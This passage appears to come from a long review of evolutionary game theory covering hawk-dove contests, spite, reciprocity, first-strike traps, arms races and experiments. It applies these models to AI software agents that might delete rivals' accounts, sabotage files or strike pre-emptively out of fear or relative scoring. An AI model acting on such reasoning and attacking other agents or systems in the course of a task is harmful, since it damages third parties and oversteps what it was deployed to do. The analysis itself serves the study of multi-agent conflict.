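| Hawk | Always uses dangerous tactics | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | Attacks, but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | Fights dangerously only in reply to a dangerous move | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | Like Retaliator, but occasionally strikes first and presses on if the opponent does not hit back | −20.1 | 26.9 |

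In a population of Hawks, Mouse does best, as expected from the hawk-dove game, and Retaliator does worst. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy does better than Retaliator, so once Retaliator is common it can stay common. Prober-Retaliator scores slightly lower there because its test attacks provoke real ones. Probing helps only against Mice, which give in. Once Mice make up more than 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

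Retaliator treats an ambiguous counterpart as peaceful until that counterpart attacks, so it doesn't need to estimate intentions. This works because a first blow is usually survivable. If a single dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing serious injury instead of 10%, striking first becomes advantageous and Hawk becomes stable. For software agents, the equivalent factor is how much damage a rival can do before the agent can respond. An agent has less reason to wait if a rival can lock it out of its own account with one command than if it would lose an hour's work.

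Maynard Smith and Price found that Hawk also does better when an uninjured retreat is penalised as heavily as a serious injury. This would apply to an animal whose whole reproductive success depends on a single fight. It also applies to an agent whose developer scores it on a single task and gives it zero for giving up, because the agent has nothing to lose by fighting. If the developer scores it over many tasks, it can give up one resource and earn its score elsewhere, like an animal that will have other chances to mate.

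Some contests involve no injury at all. Two agents that keep undoing each other's changes to a server waste computing time until one of them stops. Maynard Smith and Price treat this case separately and show that no fixed limit is stable. In a population where everyone gives up after twenty attempts, an agent that holds out for twenty-one wins every time. The stable strategy is to choose the limit at random, with probability density

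p(x) = (1/v)exp(−x/v),

where v is the value of the prize and x is the cost the agent will bear before it quits. With v = 4, each side wins half the time, for an average gain of 2, and each also spends 2 on average. Nothing is left of the prize. Suspicion plays no part in this, since each agent may know perfectly well that the other means no harm.

### Strength, possession and reputation

Maynard Smith and Parker think most real contests are lopsided, because the two sides differ in size, weapons or how much they want the prize. Animals can use these differences to avoid a fight. Funnel-web spiders competing for a web first vibrate it, which shows them who is heavier, and the lighter one leaves. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can turn it into the winner. Wrestling and antler-pushing may serve the same purpose, since an animal that is strong in a harmless fight is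 probably strong in a dangerous one too. In such contests, an agent gains most from information about its counterpart's strength, whatever that counterpart intends.

A difference between contestants can also settle a contest even if it doesn't affect who would win a fight. Consider the rule "fight if you were there first, and yield if you came second". When two followers of this rule meet, one always yields, so neither is hurt and the average payoff is 2, as in a population of doves. A hawk entering this population takes 4 from each latecomer it meets but fights every owner, for an average of −3. Overall, the hawk averages 0.5 and a dove would average 1. Neither can invade, so respect for possession is stable, even though the first to arrive may be no stronger than the second.

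The rule works only if both sides agree on who was there first. If both consider themselves the owner in a share e of contests, they fight in those contests, and the average payoff drops to 2 − 5e. When e exceeds 16%, the agents earn less than they would in a mixture of hawks and doves with no rule. Software agents could easily reach that figure. For example, two agents told to move the same service to different programming languages would each have good reason to think the service was theirs.

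A reputation for fighting can also benefit an agent. An agent that others know to be a hawk gains 4 from every counterpart that yields, instead of 1.2. Building the reputation does not lower an agent's average payoff, since hawks and doves earn the same at the stable mixture, although an unlucky agent may be injured several times before anyone notices. The advantage lasts only while such agents are rare, because two known hawks cannot each count on the other to yield, and if neither does, each loses 3 on average.

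The reputation also has to be traceable to the agent. An agent that uses a new account for every task has no record to deter others. But if counterparts can recognise which model an agent runs on, they might apply what they know of one copy to all the others, so a few fights could benefit many copies.

When animals gain respect by fighting recklessly, they also gain it by seeming reckless. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that this explains the displays of fury in some species, and that selection should then favour animals that partly discount these displays. Opponents have less reason to discount a signal that nobody can fake. Maynard Smith and Price give the example of musth, a periodic state in which a bull elephant becomes dangerous and a dark fluid runs down its face. Other elephants keep away, and the bull may gain rank for some time afterwards. An AI agent could easily send a message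 threatening retaliation, so its counterparts have little reason to believe the threat, but they might believe source code that they could inspect.

An agent gains more from a reputation for aggression when others are quick to suspect hostility, because they yield more readily.

### When scores are relative

In hawk-dove contests, a hawk attacks to get the prize, and the injury to its rival is a by-product. In a small population, the injury itself can also benefit the hawk. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the idea of a stable strategy from infinite populations to finite ones. Selection favors agents that do better than the others, and in a small group an agent can do so by making the others do worse.

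For two players, *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) defines Schaffer's condition as follows. Let π(a, b) be the payoff to a player who does a when the other does b. An action x* is stable if

π(x*, x) ≥ π(x, x*) for every alternative x.

A player who does x* must never end up with less than an opponent who does something else. Schaffer noticed that this amounts to an equilibrium of a second game, in which each player's payoff is its lead over the other. An action can meet this condition even if it leaves both players worse off. If it lowers a player's payoff by 1 and its opponent's by 3, it improves the player's lead by 2, so it meets the condition against an opponent who does nothing. Biologists call behaviour that harms both the actor and its target spite.

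How much an attacker gains from spite depends on the number of competitors. Suppose again that an attack lowers the attacker's score by 1 and a single rival's by 3. In a group of n agents, the rival's loss lowers the average score of the attacker's n − 1 rivals by 3/(n − 1). The attacker gains on that average only if 3/(n − 1) is greater than 1, so only if there are fewer than four agents. With two agents it gains 2 points on its rival, and with three it gains half a point on the average rival. With four it breaks even. With ten it falls behind by two thirds of a point, and the eight bystanders gain on both the attacker and its target.

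Whether an agent benefits from spite therefore depends on how many agents its score is compared with, rather than on the size of the market. If a developer matches agents in pairs and keeps each winner, each agent has only one relevant rival, even if ten thousand take part. A developer who keeps only the top agent creates a similar incentive. An agent one point behind the leader can give up one point to lower the leader's score by three and finish one point ahead, but a third agent that started half a point behind the second would then beat them both.

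In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) applied Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. They compared players whose preferences are shaped by selection with self-interested players, who each do the best they can for themselves given what the others do. The players shaped by selection reject a wider range of peaceful divisions and fight instead.

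Relative scoring also lowers the attack threshold of an agent whose best choice depends on whether its rival is hostile. Suppose an agent scored on its own result would lose 1 unit by attacking a peaceful rival and save 4 by attacking a hostile one. It should attack when the probability of hostility exceeds 20%. Now suppose the same agent is scored on its lead over the average of nine rivals. Doing 3 units of damage to any rival, hostile or not, adds a third of a unit to that lead. Attacking a peaceful rival now loses two thirds of a unit and failing to attack a hostile one loses four and a third, so the threshold falls to about 13%. With only two rivals, the same damage adds 1.5 units to the lead, so attacking even a peaceful rival raises the agent's score, and it should attack at any probability of hostility.

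### The value of future dealings

Repeated dealings have the opposite effect and raise the threshold. Suppose two agents each gain 5 from every peaceful round, and each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, for an expected ten rounds. An agent that breaks off over an imagined threat then loses 50. If it would lose 100 by missing a real threat, its threshold is 50/(50 + 100), or one third. The agent that found its files missing had reason to respond at a 5.8% probability of hostility, but here it should carry on. With forty expected rounds, it should break off only if that probability is above two thirds.

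This threshold applies only to responses that end the relationship, not to precautions such as backups. The calculation also assumes that the lost partner is hard to replace. If the agent can find an equally good one after missing two rounds, it loses 10 from a false alarm and the threshold drops back to 9%. Agents therefore have less reason to be patient in large anonymous markets, where another supplier is always available, than in long contracts.

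An agent that notices the first betrayal can leave, so it suffers only one. But if a rival can steal a little each round unnoticed, the harm from missing the threat grows with the length of the relationship, just as the benefits do. Expecting many rounds then favours trust less clearly.

### Generosity towards strangers

Agents seldom know whether they will meet a counterpart again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues simulated selection under this uncertainty in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot* (2011). Agents in populations of 500 met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some pairs played once and others repeatedly. Each agent saw an imperfect cue to which kind of pair it was in,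 then either defected throughout or played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

In one set of simulations, agents used Bayes' rule to judge whether an encounter was one-shot. How often they cooperated when they believed it was one-shot started close to zero and evolved under selection. Half of the pairs played only once, and each favour gave the recipient three times what the giver lost. Agents that judged an encounter to be one-shot were wrong only 16% of the time, yet they evolved to cooperate in 87% of these encounters when repeated pairs played five rounds on average, and in 96% when they played ten. When clearer cues reduced the chance of error to 7%, they still cooperated 47% of the time in the ten-round case.

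Cooperating can be the better choice even when there is a 93% chance that an encounter is a single round and only a 7% chance that it would last ten. Suppose a favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient, and the partner is willing to cooperate. An agent that cooperates in a single round ends up 1 point worse off than if it had defected. An agent that defects in what would have been ten rounds gains 3 points once but forgoes 2 points in each round, a net loss of 17. The expected loss is therefore 1.19 points from defecting (7% of 17) and 0.93 points from cooperating (93% of 1).

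In the other set, Delton and colleagues fixed the rule for acting and let selection change how much evidence an agent needed to believe that an encounter would be repeated. Selection distorted the agents' beliefs in favour of trust, so that they came to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

Selection produced generous behaviour in both sets. It did so by changing either the agents' motives or their beliefs, whichever Delton and colleagues had allowed to vary.

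In these simulations, a partner could do little harm in one encounter. At worst, it took a favour and did not return it, which lowered the agent's payoff by 1. For an agent that might lose a whole project to one act of sabotage, the same reasoning about unequal errors could favour suspicion instead. *Why humans might help strangers*, a review of the human evidence, calls the avoidance of damaging errors one plausible explanation of kindness in single encounters and also discusses others, such as competition between groups.

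### Is the generosity robust?

In *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) challenge the explanation by arguing that the reciprocity is not a bias and that it is fragile. The first claim is mainly a matter of interpretation, and the first set of simulations supports it. Those agents had the most accurate beliefs possible and cooperated because it benefited them on average, so their generosity was not a bias, just as it is not a bias to jump away from a stick that might be a snake.

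The more serious objection is that the result is fragile. Delton and colleagues checked whether accidental defections would undo it by replacing tit-for-tat with a much harsher strategy that stops cooperating for good after a single defection. Agents still evolved to cooperate in one-shot encounters, but in each simulation an agent could choose only between one cooperative strategy and constant defection.

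*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) gave simulated players a wider choice. One player could transfer any part of an endowment to another, and the transfer doubled in value. The other could then send something back on the same terms. A strategy consisted of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. When players could only match that transfer, always send more or always send less, repeated play often led to lasting cooperation.

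Cooperation collapsed when Efferson and colleagues allowed one more type of rule, which they call ambiguous reciprocity. A player with this rule sends more than it received from a stingy partner and less than it received from a generous one. When everyone is generous, how strongly a player would respond to stinginess hardly matters, so selection stops maintaining that response and it drifts. Ambiguous strategies then enter the population, and strategies that always return less than they received displace them. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and neither did quadrupling transfers instead of doubling them.

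For AI agents, the prospect of future dealings may therefore not be enough to keep selection favoring trust. A language model can follow almost any rule for responding to a partner, so the wider choice of strategies is the more realistic assumption. However, the players that took over in the simulations were only stingy, so the results do not show that repeated dealings produce suspicion or attacks.

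Efferson and colleagues also found that cooperation could survive if groups competed with each other while their members interacted repeatedly. Players then evolved to cooperate within their own group and to return less than they received from outsiders. An experiment in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea produced the same pattern. Members of two horticultural groups, living about 30 kilometres apart with no memory of hostilities between them, played the transfer game with insiders and outsiders for up to half a day's wages. Their cooperation increased over time with insiders and declined with outsiders.

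Companies that run teams of agents and replace the less successful teams would create something like this competition between groups. Such teams might come to treat outsiders coldly, even if no outsider had ever attacked them. An observer could easily mistake this coldness for a judgement that outsiders are hostile.

### Noise and forgiveness

Two agents that want to cooperate can still fall into a feud if one misreads the other. Suppose a faulty script deletes one agent's files, and the agent blames its counterpart. If it plays strict tit-for-tat, it retaliates. The counterpart, which has done nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Strict tit-for-tat in effect has an alarm threshold close to zero, because it treats every apparent attack as real. Each retaliation then gives the other side genuine evidence of hostility.

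The two agents then take turns retaliating until another error occurs. If that error makes them both attack at once, they keep attacking, because each copies the other's last move. When errors can only turn cooperation into defection, every pair of strict tit-for-tat players ends in permanent conflict if the game lasts long enough, however rare the errors are.

In 1992, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that selection can favour a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. In their simulations, strict tit-for-tat first drove back the defectors, and then a generous form took over. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and it cooperates after a defection with probability g. After a single error, each defection draws a reprisal with probability 1 − g, so the expected number of reprisals is (1 − g)/g. At g = 1/3, an error leads to an average of two reprisals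 before cooperation resumes.

Too much forgiveness invites exploitation. Suppose a favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient, and generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability g. A player who always defects against it averages 3g points per round, while two cooperating players each earn 2. Constant defection is therefore worse than cooperation as long as g is below two thirds, so an agent can forgive often without making constant defection worthwhile.

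Forgiveness at a fixed rate works less well as errors become more common. If e is now the probability that an intended act of cooperation comes across as a defection, two generous players cooperate in the long run in a share

g(1 − e)/(1 − (1 − e)(1 − g))

of their moves. At g = 1/3, they cooperate 97% of the time with an error rate of 1%, but only 75% with 10% and 44% with 30%. More forgiveness would help, up to the point at which exploitation begins to pay.

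*Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* (Boyd and Mathew, 2021) likewise finds that generous tit-for-tat restores cooperation only when errors are infrequent. Boyd and Mathew study errors in which a player defects while believing that it has cooperated. Its partner sees the defection, so the two disagree about what happened, and any punishment looks to the first player like an attack. Two agents with separate, incomplete logs of the same server could be in this situation constantly. The paper's remedy is arbitration, which gives the two players a common account of who did what.

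## Games in which fear makes attack the best reply

In a hawk-dove contest, an agent that expects an attack does best to back off, but in other contests backing off may not protect it. If a rival on the same server can delete an agent's account before the agent reacts, the agent may be able to protect itself only by deleting the rival's account first. In a first-strike game like this one, an agent does best to hold back unless the other side is likely to attack, in which case it does best to attack. An attack made because of that expectation is called pre-emptive.

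### A war that nobody wants

| Payoff to | Against a restrained agent | Against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained agent | 4 | −10 |
| An attacker | 3 | −2 |

Let p be the chance that the counterpart attacks. An agent that holds back earns 4 − 14p on average, and one that attacks earns 3 − 5p, so attacking is better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. The formula for false alarms and misses gives the same threshold, 1/(1 + 8), because attacking a peaceful counterpart loses 1 and failing to attack a hostile one loses 8.

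In this game, an agent earns 4 in peace and at most 3 by attacking, so it has no reason to attack a counterpart it knows to be peaceful, but fear of being attacked can make attacking its best reply. Political theorists call this predicament the Hobbesian trap, after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a homeowner who confronts a burglar when both have guns and each is tempted to shoot first.

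John Rawls and other philosophers read Hobbes as describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is better whatever the other side does. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that this leaves out fear, which Hobbes considered a main cause of war. The difference also matters for AI agents, because if the payoff for attacking a restrained agent were 5 instead of 3, the game in the table would become a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that its counterpart was peaceful would no longer stop an agent from attacking.

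Attackers in a first-strike game gain an advantage as they become more common, whereas in the hawk-dove game they lose it. If a share x of the population attacks, attackers outscore restrained agents by 9x − 1. Selection removes the attackers when x is below one ninth, but above that share they spread until everyone attacks and earns −2. Universal restraint is therefore evolutionarily stable, and so is universal attack, because a lone agent that holds back among attackers earns −10.

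Agents that suspect others of hostility can therefore make hostility more common. Suppose 5% of agents attack everyone they meet. Agents that know this hold back and earn 3.30. A few biased agents believe the figure is 15%, so they attack and earn 2.75, and selection removes them while they are rare. But if a software update makes 7% of the population biased in this way, 12% of agents attack. Attacking then earns 2.40 and holding back earns 2.32, so even agents with accurate beliefs do better by attacking. The new attackers act only out of fear, but they do their victims the same harm. Once the whole population has turned to attack, a new observer will find agents that correctly expect to be attacked.

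Defences that need few resources counteract this feedback. If a backup reduces the result of being struck while restrained from −10 to −3, a miss loses only 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. Fear of attackers then justifies a strike only when they make up more than half of the population.

### Random experiments and the safer choice

Since both outcomes are stable, selection alone does not determine which one a population reaches. Chance can decide the outcome, because developers try new prompts and models behave unpredictably. In a game like this, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a counterpart equally likely to choose either action. Against such a counterpart, attacking averages 0.5 and holding back averages −3, so attacking is risk-dominant even though both agents do better when both hold back.

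Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied finite populations in which successful strategies spread and agents also switch at random. They found that the risk-dominant outcome prevails in the long run, because fewer simultaneous switches are needed to reach it than to leave it. Suppose a population has 90 peaceful agents, each scored on its average result against all the others. If nine become attackers in the same round, they do slightly worse than the rest and selection restores peace. If ten do, they average 2.49 against 2.43 for the rest, and attack spreads. A population at war returns to peace only if at least 81 agents switch to restraint together.

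If each agent switches with a small probability ε, the chance of the first event is roughly proportional to ε¹⁰, and that of the second to ε⁸¹. Both chances shrink as ε falls, but the second shrinks so much faster that the population spends almost all its time at war.

The long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive. If each agent has a 1% chance of switching at random in each round, ten simultaneous switches happen about once in 36 million rounds, provided selection undoes smaller disturbances in between. With a 5% chance, they happen about once in 70 rounds. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that Young also predicted the risk-dominant outcome in 1993, and that Ellison showed in the same year how slow the transition can be. It also cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that any stable state can prevail under suitably chosen error rates. For example, a developer who rewrites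 prompts mainly after bad results would disturb a population at war more often than one at peace.

The result also depends on how agents meet. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) paired agents at random and let strategies spread according to the payoffs they actually received in those pairings. In their model, the outcome with the higher payoff for everyone prevails.

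To illustrate the difference, suppose each of the same 90 agents plays one counterpart per round, and agents then copy whichever strategy did better on average. If two agents in a population at war switch to restraint and happen to meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns −2, and the others copy them. Peace breaks down only if at least seven agents switch to attack at once, so peace is now much easier to reach than to lose.

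A developer who tests every agent against every other before choosing which to copy creates conditions closer to those in which war prevails, while copying whichever agent did best in a single round of real encounters is closer to the conditions in which peace prevails. Neither model includes beliefs, because the agents inherit an action without any estimate of hostility.

### How a few aggressors frighten everyone

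In the models above, many agents have to change at once for a peaceful population to turn to war. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that rational agents can reach the same outcome with no such accident, if they are unsure about each other's motives. Two sides each decide whether to acquire weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A side that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Arming has a cost c, which only the side itself knows, and arming alone brings a small gain μ. A side that expects its rival to arm with probability p should arm if

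c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose that d = 10, μ = 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The 5% of agents whose cost is below 0.4 arm whatever their rivals do. The others know this, so each expects at least a 5% chance of meeting an armed rival. This makes arming worthwhile for any agent whose cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88, which is 11% of all agents. But if 11% arm, agents with higher costs should arm too. The share rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

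The agents reason through all of this before anyone acts. No agent misjudges the odds, and everyone, including the aggressors, would have preferred that nobody arm. Making the aggressors rarer does not help in this example. If only one agent in a hundred is an aggressor, the reasoning takes more steps but still ends with everyone armed.

Selection could produce the same sequence even if the agents did not reason. At each stage, agents just above the current cut-off would score better by arming, so a process that rewards results would push them to arm. This is an inference, since Baliga and Sjöström assume rational players and do not model selection.

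Fear spreads to every agent only under the multiplier condition. This requires that an agent that expects everyone with a lower cost of arming to arm would lose at least as much, on average, by staying unarmed as by arming. Formally, F(c)d must be at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of agents with a cost below c and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed opponent. The condition fails if too few agents have low costs. Suppose d is 10 and only 5% of agents have a cost below 4. An agent whose cost is exactly 4 then risks an expected loss of just 0.5 from those agents, so it stays unarmed and the fear spreads no further.

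The process also requires uncertainty on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström note that no contagion can occur if everyone knows one player's preferences. A company might therefore stop the spiral on its own by letting counterparts verify its agent's instructions, provided those instructions determined what the agent did.

Schaefer and Sohn argue that trust can break down even when no agent enjoys conquest. In their model, people care about how their holdings compare with others', and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. A similar problem could arise among AI agents that are scored relative to one another if their developers do not disclose the scoring method.

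### When talk helps

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two sides exchange messages before choosing. The messages are cheap talk, which means that they are free to send and bind nobody. Every agent wants its rival to stay unarmed, so one might expect all agents to send the same reassuring message and learn nothing from it. But there is an equilibrium in which the messages are informative:

| Type of agent | Cost of arming | Message | When it arms |
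|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Conciliatory | Always |
| Fairly tough | Slightly higher | Threatening | If the rival's message is conciliatory |
| Normal | Highest | Conciliatory | If the rival's message is threatening |

Very tough agents send conciliatory messages to catch normal agents unarmed, while normal agents send them because a threat would only lead to more arms races. Fairly tough agents care most about doing the same as their rival, and a threat settles what the rival will do. Two fairly tough agents that threaten each other therefore recognise that neither needs to arm.

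After two conciliatory messages, each side knows that the other is not fairly tough. This removes the intermediate types through which fear would otherwise spread from the aggressors to everyone else. Suppose the costs are the same as before but μ is only 0.01, so that one agent in 800 arms regardless. Everyone arms without talk, but with it about 92% of agents count as normal, 6% as very tough and 2% as fairly tough, and both sides stay unarmed in about 85% of encounters. This share approaches 100% as the aggressors become rarer.

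A normal agent still occasionally trusts a very tough one and loses 10, so a friendly message does not prove friendly intentions. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk does not help if striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then probably a prisoner's dilemma. Talk also does not help when a warning system is faulty, as in Schelling's model, where one side attacks because of a false alarm and the other fears that it will.

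### Conflicts that begin by mistake and end

Feuds between strict tit-for-tat players can last indefinitely after one misread action. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) explains why rational agents would eventually stop. In its model, two groups take turns acting, each time through a new representative who sees only whether the other group's last action looked peaceful. The only possible mistake is to see a peaceful action as hostile. There is a small chance that the other group consists entirely of committed aggressors.

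In the first-strike game, suppose there is a 5% prior chance that the other group is aggressive and a 2% chance that a peaceful action looks hostile. A representative who attacks can expect only −2, because the next representative will see the attack and attack back. One who holds back earns 4 if the other group is normal and reads the action correctly, and −10 otherwise. Holding back is better as long as the probability that the other group is aggressive stays below about 42%.

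A representative who sees an apparent attack on the first turn uses Bayes' rule to put this probability at 72%, and attacks. The next representative knows that a misreading on either of two turns could have started the fighting, and estimates 57%. The estimate falls to 47% on the third turn and 40% on the fourth. The fourth representative therefore tries a peaceful action. If the other group is normal and reads it correctly, cooperation resumes until the next misreading.

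Fighting gradually stops being evidence that the other group is hostile, because an accident would eventually have started it even between two peaceful groups. An agent that never allowed for accidents would not reach this conclusion and would keep fighting.

Clearer signals can prolong a conflict. If only 0.2% of peaceful actions look hostile, an apparent attack on the first turn raises the probability that the other group is aggressive to 96%, and the groups do not try peace again until the 37th turn. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero as misreadings become rarer, unless aggressive groups also become rare. Conflicts also last longer when being exploited does more harm or peace is less valuable.

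The spiral depends on limited memory. A group that knew the other side had misread its peaceful action would realise it could infer nothing from the reprisal about the other side's character, and would resume cooperation at once. An AI agent that starts each session with only a short note from the last one resembles the groups' representatives in the model. Spirals still occur in the model when representatives see a longer record of recent actions, but a full record of who did what would prevent them.

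### Pre-emptive attack in the laboratory

Economists and psychologists have tested whether fear alone makes people attack. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each player in an anonymous pair 1,500 yen and up to a minute to press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen. The other player then lost 1,000 yen, which nobody received, and could no longer press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

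Almost half of the players pressed. In a second condition, only one player in each pair had a working button. That player had nothing to fear, and one of 26 pressed it. This comparison isolates fear, because the button did the same damage in both conditions. Jeon and Mago (2026) add in their review, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, that when players could buy a defence against the other's strike, most of those who had chosen to strike switched to the defence.

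If both players are equally fast, pressing the button makes sense once the chance that the other will press exceeds 18%. Enough players pressed that those who feared a strike were right to do the same. A later experiment with smaller stakes, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), gave 176 students 1,000 yen each and reduced the damage from a strike to 500 yen, which raises the threshold to 33%. Only 19.3% pressed, compared with about 30% in a similar version of the original game. At that rate, pressing lost 139 yen on average and waiting lost 97. Those who pressed may have overestimated the danger, or they may have been willing to pay for certainty and so pressed at a lower perceived risk. The pressing rates alone don't show which.

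Both versions also sorted players into groups, the later one by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other group.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players earned money over many rounds. In any round, a player could pay to "deactivate" the other, which wiped out the victim's earnings, sharply reduced what the victim could earn later and made retaliation impossible. According to Jeon and Mago's review, nobody did this when only one player had the option, but the deactivation rate was 77.8% when both had it. Most attacks came in the first round, and pairs that got through it without an attack grew to trust each other.

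Some people, however, attack even when they are safe. Jeon and Mago cite two other experiments in which 11% and 15.5% of players destroyed a stranger's money even though the stranger could do nothing to them. The stakes were different, but if similar shares of players attacked without cause in the first-strike game above, that would be about enough to justify a pre-emptive strike.

In a 2019 experiment by Abbink and colleagues, players could buy weapons each round. A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more weapons than the victim, and if they had the same number, it destroyed both. Players struck much less often when they could not see how many weapons the other had, and far more often when one side started with a lead. Uncertainty about a rival's strength discouraged attacks in this experiment, unlike uncertainty about a rival's intentions, which encourages them. Players also struck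 less often when they could earn money only by bargaining with each other.

These results show that ordinary people will attack out of fear even when they have nothing to gain. The experiments did not test whether selection favours such people, because no strategy spread or died out according to how well it did.

### Agents that may have witnesses

The games so far assume that the agents know who is taking part, but an agent on an open network cannot know this. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines how this affects the Dark Forest argument, which holds that an agent should strike any potential threat as soon as it finds one. The argument is named after a science fiction novel by Liu Cixin and usually concerns civilisations in space. Dam applies it to any agent that has found another nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither.

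The agent in Dam's model wants to survive for as many steps as possible. Other agents that it has not noticed may attack it, help it or strike the agent it has found, and they may do so in response to its choice. Let m be the number of extra steps that the better course gives the agent if no unseen agent acts. Let a be its chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and n the number of steps after the first. That course remains better in expectation, whatever else the agent believes, only while the probability that an unseen agent acts is at most

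m/(m + a(n − 1)).

The term a(n − 1) is the most that unseen agents could take away from the course by favouring an alternative, for instance by attacking an agent that strikes but protecting one that holds back. Dam proves that m is always smaller than this term, so the threshold is always below one half.

In one example, the agent knows that a rival it has found will attack at every later step. The rival's attacks succeed 99% of the time, the agent's strikes succeed 90% of the time, and the agent survives a quiet step 90% of the time. Over two later steps, the agent expects to be present at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The margin is 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. A 4% chance that someone unseen will act can therefore defeat the long-term case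 for striking first, even against a known aggressor.

The fall to 0.039 depends on helpers that could keep the agent alive almost indefinitely. If no unseen agent would help, the threshold over two hundred steps is 0.474. The threshold also rises if unseen agents are too far away to respond quickly. Over six later steps, it exceeds one half if no response can arrive before the third step. AI agents that share a server have little reason to count on that delay.

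These results do not imply that an agent should hold back. Above the threshold, striking is still the best choice under some beliefs about unseen agents, though not under others. The limit of one half also applies to doing nothing, and it does not apply when the agent knows that every other course would destroy it. Dam also constructs a case in which a needless strike prolongs the attacker's survival. The strike reveals the attacker to a weak enemy, which attacks first, and a strong enemy then looks for a target that is more likely to still be there.

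Dam's theorem limits how far facts about one rival can justify a strike. It is about decisions and does not model selection, so it does not show whether agents that strike first become more common. That would depend on whether there are witnesses, how they respond to attackers, and whether their responses affect which agents developers keep.

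## Simulated agents that plan or learn against rivals

The agents in the last section's games mostly chose between two actions with payoffs they knew. Simulated agents can face problems where they act over many steps and must work out what a rival wants from imperfect evidence. Some plan by calculating the consequences of each action from a model of the world that a programmer gave them. Others learn by trial and error. Only learning is a form of selection, but planning agents can show what fear would lead a competent agent to do.

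### A rival that is catching up

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilisations in space that grow stronger at different rates. They act one at a time, and each can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a weaker civilisation within reach, which then loses 1 point and restarts its development. In the most revealing runs, a strong civilisation has to decide what to do about a weaker one that may soon overtake it.

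The agents differ in how deeply they reason. A level 1 agent assumes its rival acts at random. A level 2 agent assumes its rival is a level 1 agent, so it works out what that rival believes and wants. The agents also differ in their penalty for attacking. Selfish agents lose no points, while reluctant ones lose 0.1 points, which represents a dislike of destroying others.

| What the strong agent assumes about its rival | Attacks if both are selfish | Attacks if both are reluctant |
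|---|---|---|
| It acts at random (level 1) | Always | More often, the surer it is of being overtaken |
| It reasons, and its motives are known (level 2) | Always | Never |
| It reasons, and is equally likely to be selfish or reluctant (level 2) | Not tested | In up to 23% of runs |

A reluctant level 1 agent attacks because a rival that acts at random will eventually attack, which becomes dangerous once the rival is stronger. A level 2 agent recognizes that a reluctant rival would have no reason to attack after overtaking it, because the agent would then be too weak to threaten the rival. Deeper reasoning therefore eliminated these attacks, which qualifies the paper's title. The Hobbesian trap, in which fear makes attacking the best response, returned only when Kuusela and Roy made the level 2 agent unsure of its rival's motives.

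The 23% figure is the highest of sixteen estimates, each with a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so the true frequency is almost unknown. The pattern across the sixteen cases is more convincing, because the agent attacked in some runs of all eight cases where it predicted it would probably be overtaken, and in none of the other eight.

The strong agent was also wrong about its rival. Both civilisations were reluctant, but Kuusela and Roy made each believe the other had a 50% chance of being selfish. The simulation shows that an agent that overestimates hostility may attack a peaceful rival, but not how it would come to overestimate hostility. The level 1 agent makes a similar mistake, seeing danger where there is none because it treats a reasoning rival as a random one.

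The payoffs also mean that even a small risk of being destroyed can justify an attack. If one attack removed the danger for good, a reluctant agent should attack whenever its chance of being destroyed exceeded 10%, because it loses 0.1 by attacking and 1 by being destroyed. For a selfish agent, the threshold is zero. In longer runs where attacking carried no penalty, the stronger agent attacked on about half of its turns, although it gained nothing by doing so. Kuusela and Roy think it could not plan far enough ahead to recognize its weakened rival as a threat. If so, it was choosing at random between options that looked equally good, not responding to danger.

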